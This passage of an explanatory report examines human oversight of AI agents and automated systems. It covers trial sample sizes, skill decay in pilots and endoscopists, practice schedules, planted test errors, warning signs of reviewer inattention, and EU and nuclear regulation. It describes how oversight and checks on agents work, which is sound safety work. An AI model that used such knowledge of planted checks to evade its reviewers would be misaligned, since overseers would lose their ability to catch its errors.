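n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 – p₁) + p₂(1 – p₂)] / (p₁ – p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding one that does. To tell a detection rate of 90% from one of 70%,

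n = 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.21) / 0.04 = 58.8

The trial needs 59 operators for each design, or 118 in total. Stricter formulas give up to 72 for each design. If operators work in pairs and respond together, each pair counts as one operator, so the trial needs twice as many people.

| Detection rates to tell apart | Operators for each design | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 90% and 50% | 17 | 34 |
| 90% and 70% | 59 | 118 |
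| 90% and 80% | 196 | 392 |

A trial with eight crews per design, by contrast, would be almost useless for this purpose. The designs would have to differ by at least five crews to reach statistical significance. If the true rates were 90% and 70%, a difference that large would appear only about 3% of the time. This is why Wickens and colleagues insist that researchers who report no difference should also report how likely they were to find one.

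Few plants employ 118 reactor operators, but a designer can learn more from a smaller group by having every operator do routine work with both designs. This works as long as the agent fails only at the end of the last session, when half of the operators are using design A and half are using design B. It gives a precise comparison of routine performance, although each operator still experiences only one surprise failure.

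Recording how long people take to notice the failure also gives more information than recording only whether they notice it. Suppose these times have a standard deviation of 60 seconds, and a difference of 40 seconds between designs would matter. The trial then needs 2 × 7.84 × (60 / 40)², or about 36 operators for each design. The designer has to decide in advance how to count people who never notice the failure.

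It is also easier to show that a design is bad with a small trial than to show that it is good. If 8 of 20 operators miss the failure, the true miss rate is probably between 22% and 61%, which is bad enough to start the design again. If all 20 catch it, the designer can be 95% confident only that the true miss rate is below 14%.

### What changes over months

Even a large trial shows only how people behaved at the time. Over the following months, operators see the agent succeed hundreds of times, and developers update it. Colleagues who used to run batches by hand retire, and their replacements have only watched the agent do it. SafeTeam points out that people's new working habits can also require changes to the technology. A plant should therefore repeat at least part of the trial after a major update or a large change in staff.

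Loss of skill is especially hard to notice, because nobody needs the skill until the agent fails. Experiments on moving tasks between people and machines provide little evidence about it. Johnson reports that none of the 35 studies in the meta-analysis measured whether people kept their skills over the long term. Two studies had people do the task manually afterwards. One found no difference between fixed and changing automation, and the other suggested a slight decline with the changing kind. Studies of pilots and of doctors who look for growths in the bowel provide more evidence.

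### What pilots lose

Casner and colleagues separated the skill of flying an aircraft by hand from the thinking that goes with it. Their 16 pilots had flown an average of almost 18,000 hours. All had practised flying without an autopilot or flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) in their original training, but only two still did so at least sometimes.

The pilots' manual flying skills were mostly intact. On approach to the airport, all of them stayed within 300 feet of their assigned altitudes, with or without the flight director. They had more trouble controlling their speed when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, which suggests that their control was less secure when they were busy.

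The 16 pilots did much worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons without the flight computer, which none of them still practised. Seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and only one completed the exercise without an error of this kind. Most could still operate the equipment, but they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

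Pilots whose minds wandered more often also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of .56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these skills by following what the computer does and lose them by letting it work unobserved. This is plausible, but mind wandering could also cause errors directly, without any loss of skill. The experiment also had no earlier test and no comparison group, which is a more basic weakness. It shows what these pilots could not do, but not whether they had once done it better or whether automation caused any decline.

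Other studies found more serious problems with manual control. Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, had 30 airline pilots fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. They performed below the standard for a US airline transport pilot certificate on all five, though that standard is only a rough substitute for each pilot's own earlier score. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, which published the study, the pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill. An employer therefore can't rely on asking people whether they need practice.

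*Flying the Needles* (2016) describes a larger test in which 126 randomly selected pilots flew a precise landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month and use automation heavily, were less accurate than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. The two groups differed in both how often they flew and how much automation they used, so the comparison can't separate the effects of practice and automation.

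These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured errors differently. The larger study measured average deviation, while Casner and colleagues counted an error only when a pilot strayed by a large amount, such as 300 feet. Pilots may lose precision long before they stray that far.

*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, examined which kinds of thinking fade when pilots stop flying. It compared eight pilots who were flying regularly with eight who had stopped 6 to 12 months earlier and eight who had stopped 12 to 24 months earlier. Collecting information, combining it and making estimates seemed to suffer more than planning or communicating. Knowledge of how the automation works was also especially vulnerable. The groups were very small. The study also tested time away from flying rather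 than time spent with automation, so it is more relevant to an operator who returns from a year's leave than to one who has watched an agent all year.

### What happened to endoscopists who worked with AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

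Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience. After the introduction, they worked with AI on some days and without it on others. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, and compared roughly three months before the introduction with three months after it.

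| Examinations without AI | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examinations | 795 | 648 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Adenomas found per examination | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Advanced adenomas found per examination | 0.062 | 0.063 |

The detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The decline remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age, sex and symptoms. The number of adenomas per examination did not change significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

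This was an observational study without a group of doctors who never used AI, so something else, such as a heavier workload, could have caused the decline. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors who were hurrying would probably have found fewer adenomas even if their skill was unchanged. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which would have helped to show whether they were hurrying.

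Zhou also notes that it is unclear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to an examination without AI, and that the doctors' overall detection rate was low by American standards. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that the decline could also be due to chance, since it was largest at the centres with the highest initial rates, and unusually high rates tend to fall back.

If AI did cause the decline, the doctors may have lost attention rather than skill, since three months is a short time to forget something after doing it for 27 years. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused when working without it.

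Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after it. The less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Afterwards, they were not significantly better than before AI, but they were no worse.

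Pedersen and colleagues think timing explains the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so any loss of attention among the Norwegians could have disappeared. The experienced Norwegians also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have come to rely on it.

The Norwegian study is also less conclusive than its size suggests. Pedersen and colleagues calculated that detecting a change from 30% to 35% required 688 examinations per phase in each experience group, but the formula above gives 1,372. Their results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall to about 23%, a rise to about 31%, or anything in between, so a moderate loss of skill remains possible.

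Other evidence is more reassuring. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial, interprets a study that followed doctors for three years as showing that they learned rather than lost skill, although they might have improved over that time anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A hospital that wants to know whether its own doctors are losing skill should measure their unassisted work while the AI is in regular use, because testing them only after removing it could miss a temporary decline.

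### Keeping skills and attention alive

Scheduled manual practice has the most direct support. The National Academies cite one study in which manual work improved skill retention, and the pilots in *Flying the Needles* who had practised recently did better. But the practice has to include the thinking. Casner and colleagues doubt that following a flight director by hand is enough to keep pilots' instrument skills sharp. Similarly, a reactor operator should plan and run a batch, not just turn the valve to the setting the agent suggests.

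Nobody has established how often people need to practise. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment in which pilots' memory for procedures deteriorated significantly during four months without flying, while their manual control held up well. This suggests that people need to practise the mental parts of a task more often than every four months.

Practice on the real system can also fail for organisational reasons. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a training company's survey of about two dozen airlines. Some respondents said that pilots avoid flying by hand because they fear the airline's flight data monitoring will flag their deviations. Many airlines discourage or forbid manual flying practice on passenger flights, although the FAA recommends more opportunities for it. The survey is small and the company has an interest in training, but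 the same problem could arise elsewhere. For example, plant operators would probably stop volunteering to run batches manually if every imperfect batch counted against them.

Simulators let people practise failures that would be too dangerous to cause on purpose. But in Casner and colleagues' study, pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better on any of the three failures. The airlines may have used the same few failures each time, so that pilots learned to recognise those instead of how to investigate a new one. A plant should therefore vary the failures and sometimes include one that the procedures don't cover.

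Planted test cases keep reviewers from concluding that the agent is never wrong. The employer has to block any harmful result automatically and tell the reviewer soon afterwards, which is practical for an AI agent's payment requests but not for a live reactor. Planted cases also measure something different from the trial, because reviewers who know about the planted errors expect them. Learning much about one reviewer takes time. Someone who gets one planted error a week and catches 45 of 50 in a year has a true detection rate somewhere between 79% and 96%.

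Rotating people between roles could give them both variety and practice. *Work Design in Times of Digitalization* (Mlekus, 2021) combined 56 studies with 284,086 participants and found that rotation was linked to higher job satisfaction, less stress and burnout, and better productivity. Moving between whole jobs was more strongly linked to learning, while alternating between tasks within a job was more strongly linked to people's attitudes to their work.

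That meta-analysis did not measure situation awareness, so it can't show that rotation helps people notice an agent's failures. Most of the studies were also correlational, and successful companies may be more likely to offer rotation. Moving an operator from watching one agent to watching another adds variety but no practice, so rotation would help maintain skill only if it included manual work, such as spending every fourth week on a manually controlled reactor. *Flying the Needles* proposes a similar arrangement, in which long-haul pilots also fly short routes. People who rotate in need time to get a feel for the process, so it is better to rotate them between shifts, with an overlap, than in the middle of a batch.

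For the reactor, it would be reasonable to start with operators running one batch manually every month and handling a simulated failure every quarter, with the type of failure varied. Rotating operators through manual work would also be worthwhile if the plant has any. People who review AI agents' work would benefit more from checking work with planted errors and occasionally doing a whole job themselves. These schedules are judgements, and the plant or company should adjust them once it has its own results.

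### Signs that people have drifted away

Operating data can show that people are paying less attention before an accident does, but every sign also has an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Innocent explanation | How to tell |
|---|---|---|
| Review times keep shrinking | Reviewers have become more skilled, or the cases have become easier | See whether they still catch planted errors and still spend longer on difficult cases |
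| Reviewers agree with the agent almost every time | The agent is almost always right | Have someone else check a random sample of approved cases |
| Reviewers miss planted errors | The errors were unrealistic or too subtle | Give the same errors to an expert who has plenty of time |
| Reviewers rarely open the supporting evidence | The summary already shows what they need | Plant an error that only the evidence reveals |
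| Operators rarely choose manual control | The rules or the workload discourage it | Ask them, and offer protected time for practice |
| Control is rougher just after a takeover | Conditions were unusually difficult | Compare takeovers in similar conditions |

Agreement is the easiest of these signs to misread, because its meaning depends on how often the agent is wrong. Suppose a reviewer approves 998 of 1,000 actions. If an independent check of a sample suggests that the agent is wrong 3% of the time, about 30 of the actions were wrong, and the reviewer, who rejected only two, caught at most 7% of the errors. If the check suggests that the agent is wrong only 0.2% of the time, a careful reviewer would also approve about 998.

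Halldale gives an example of the last sign in the table. At one airline, 25 to 30% of pilots used the rudder heavily after switching off the autopilot on approach. Their landings were not necessarily rated as bad, so an airline that looked only at landings could have missed the problem.

The safest approach is to look for several signs that change together and to compare people with their own earlier results. A team that halves its review times but still catches planted errors has probably become more efficient. If it also starts to miss those errors, the company should give each reviewer fewer cases or change what reviewers have to decide, and do so before blaming anyone.

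### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to make effective human oversight possible. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, monitor it, detect anomalies, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These duties apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14 doesn't set a minimum level of attention or require anyone to measure attention.

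That makes the duty hard to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on providers and neglects the design and working conditions that cause the bias. A reviewer with 36 seconds per request could understand automation bias and still lack the time to resist it. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that the usual methods of checking compliance don't easily cover whether oversight is effective. An inspector can quickly confirm that a stop button exists, but needs something like the trial described above to find out whether anyone would press it in time.

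The EU has also postponed these duties. According to The National Law Review, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include AI for employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

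The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning covers human-AI teaming. Designers should support the user's situation awareness, but the guidance isn't legally binding and doesn't require airlines to measure engagement during operation.

Nuclear regulation comes closest to checking that people stay engaged and aware, both before and after a system enters service. NUREG-0711, the guide that NRC staff use to review human factors, calls for simulator tests in which operating crews use the finished control room design. It recommends measuring situation awareness and workload, among other things. It also calls for a programme to monitor human performance once the plant is running, but the guide doesn't make engagement a separate measure.

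None of these documents requires measuring engagement directly. European car rules are more specific in requiring a warning when drivers take their hands off the wheel, but that warning depends only on where the hands are.
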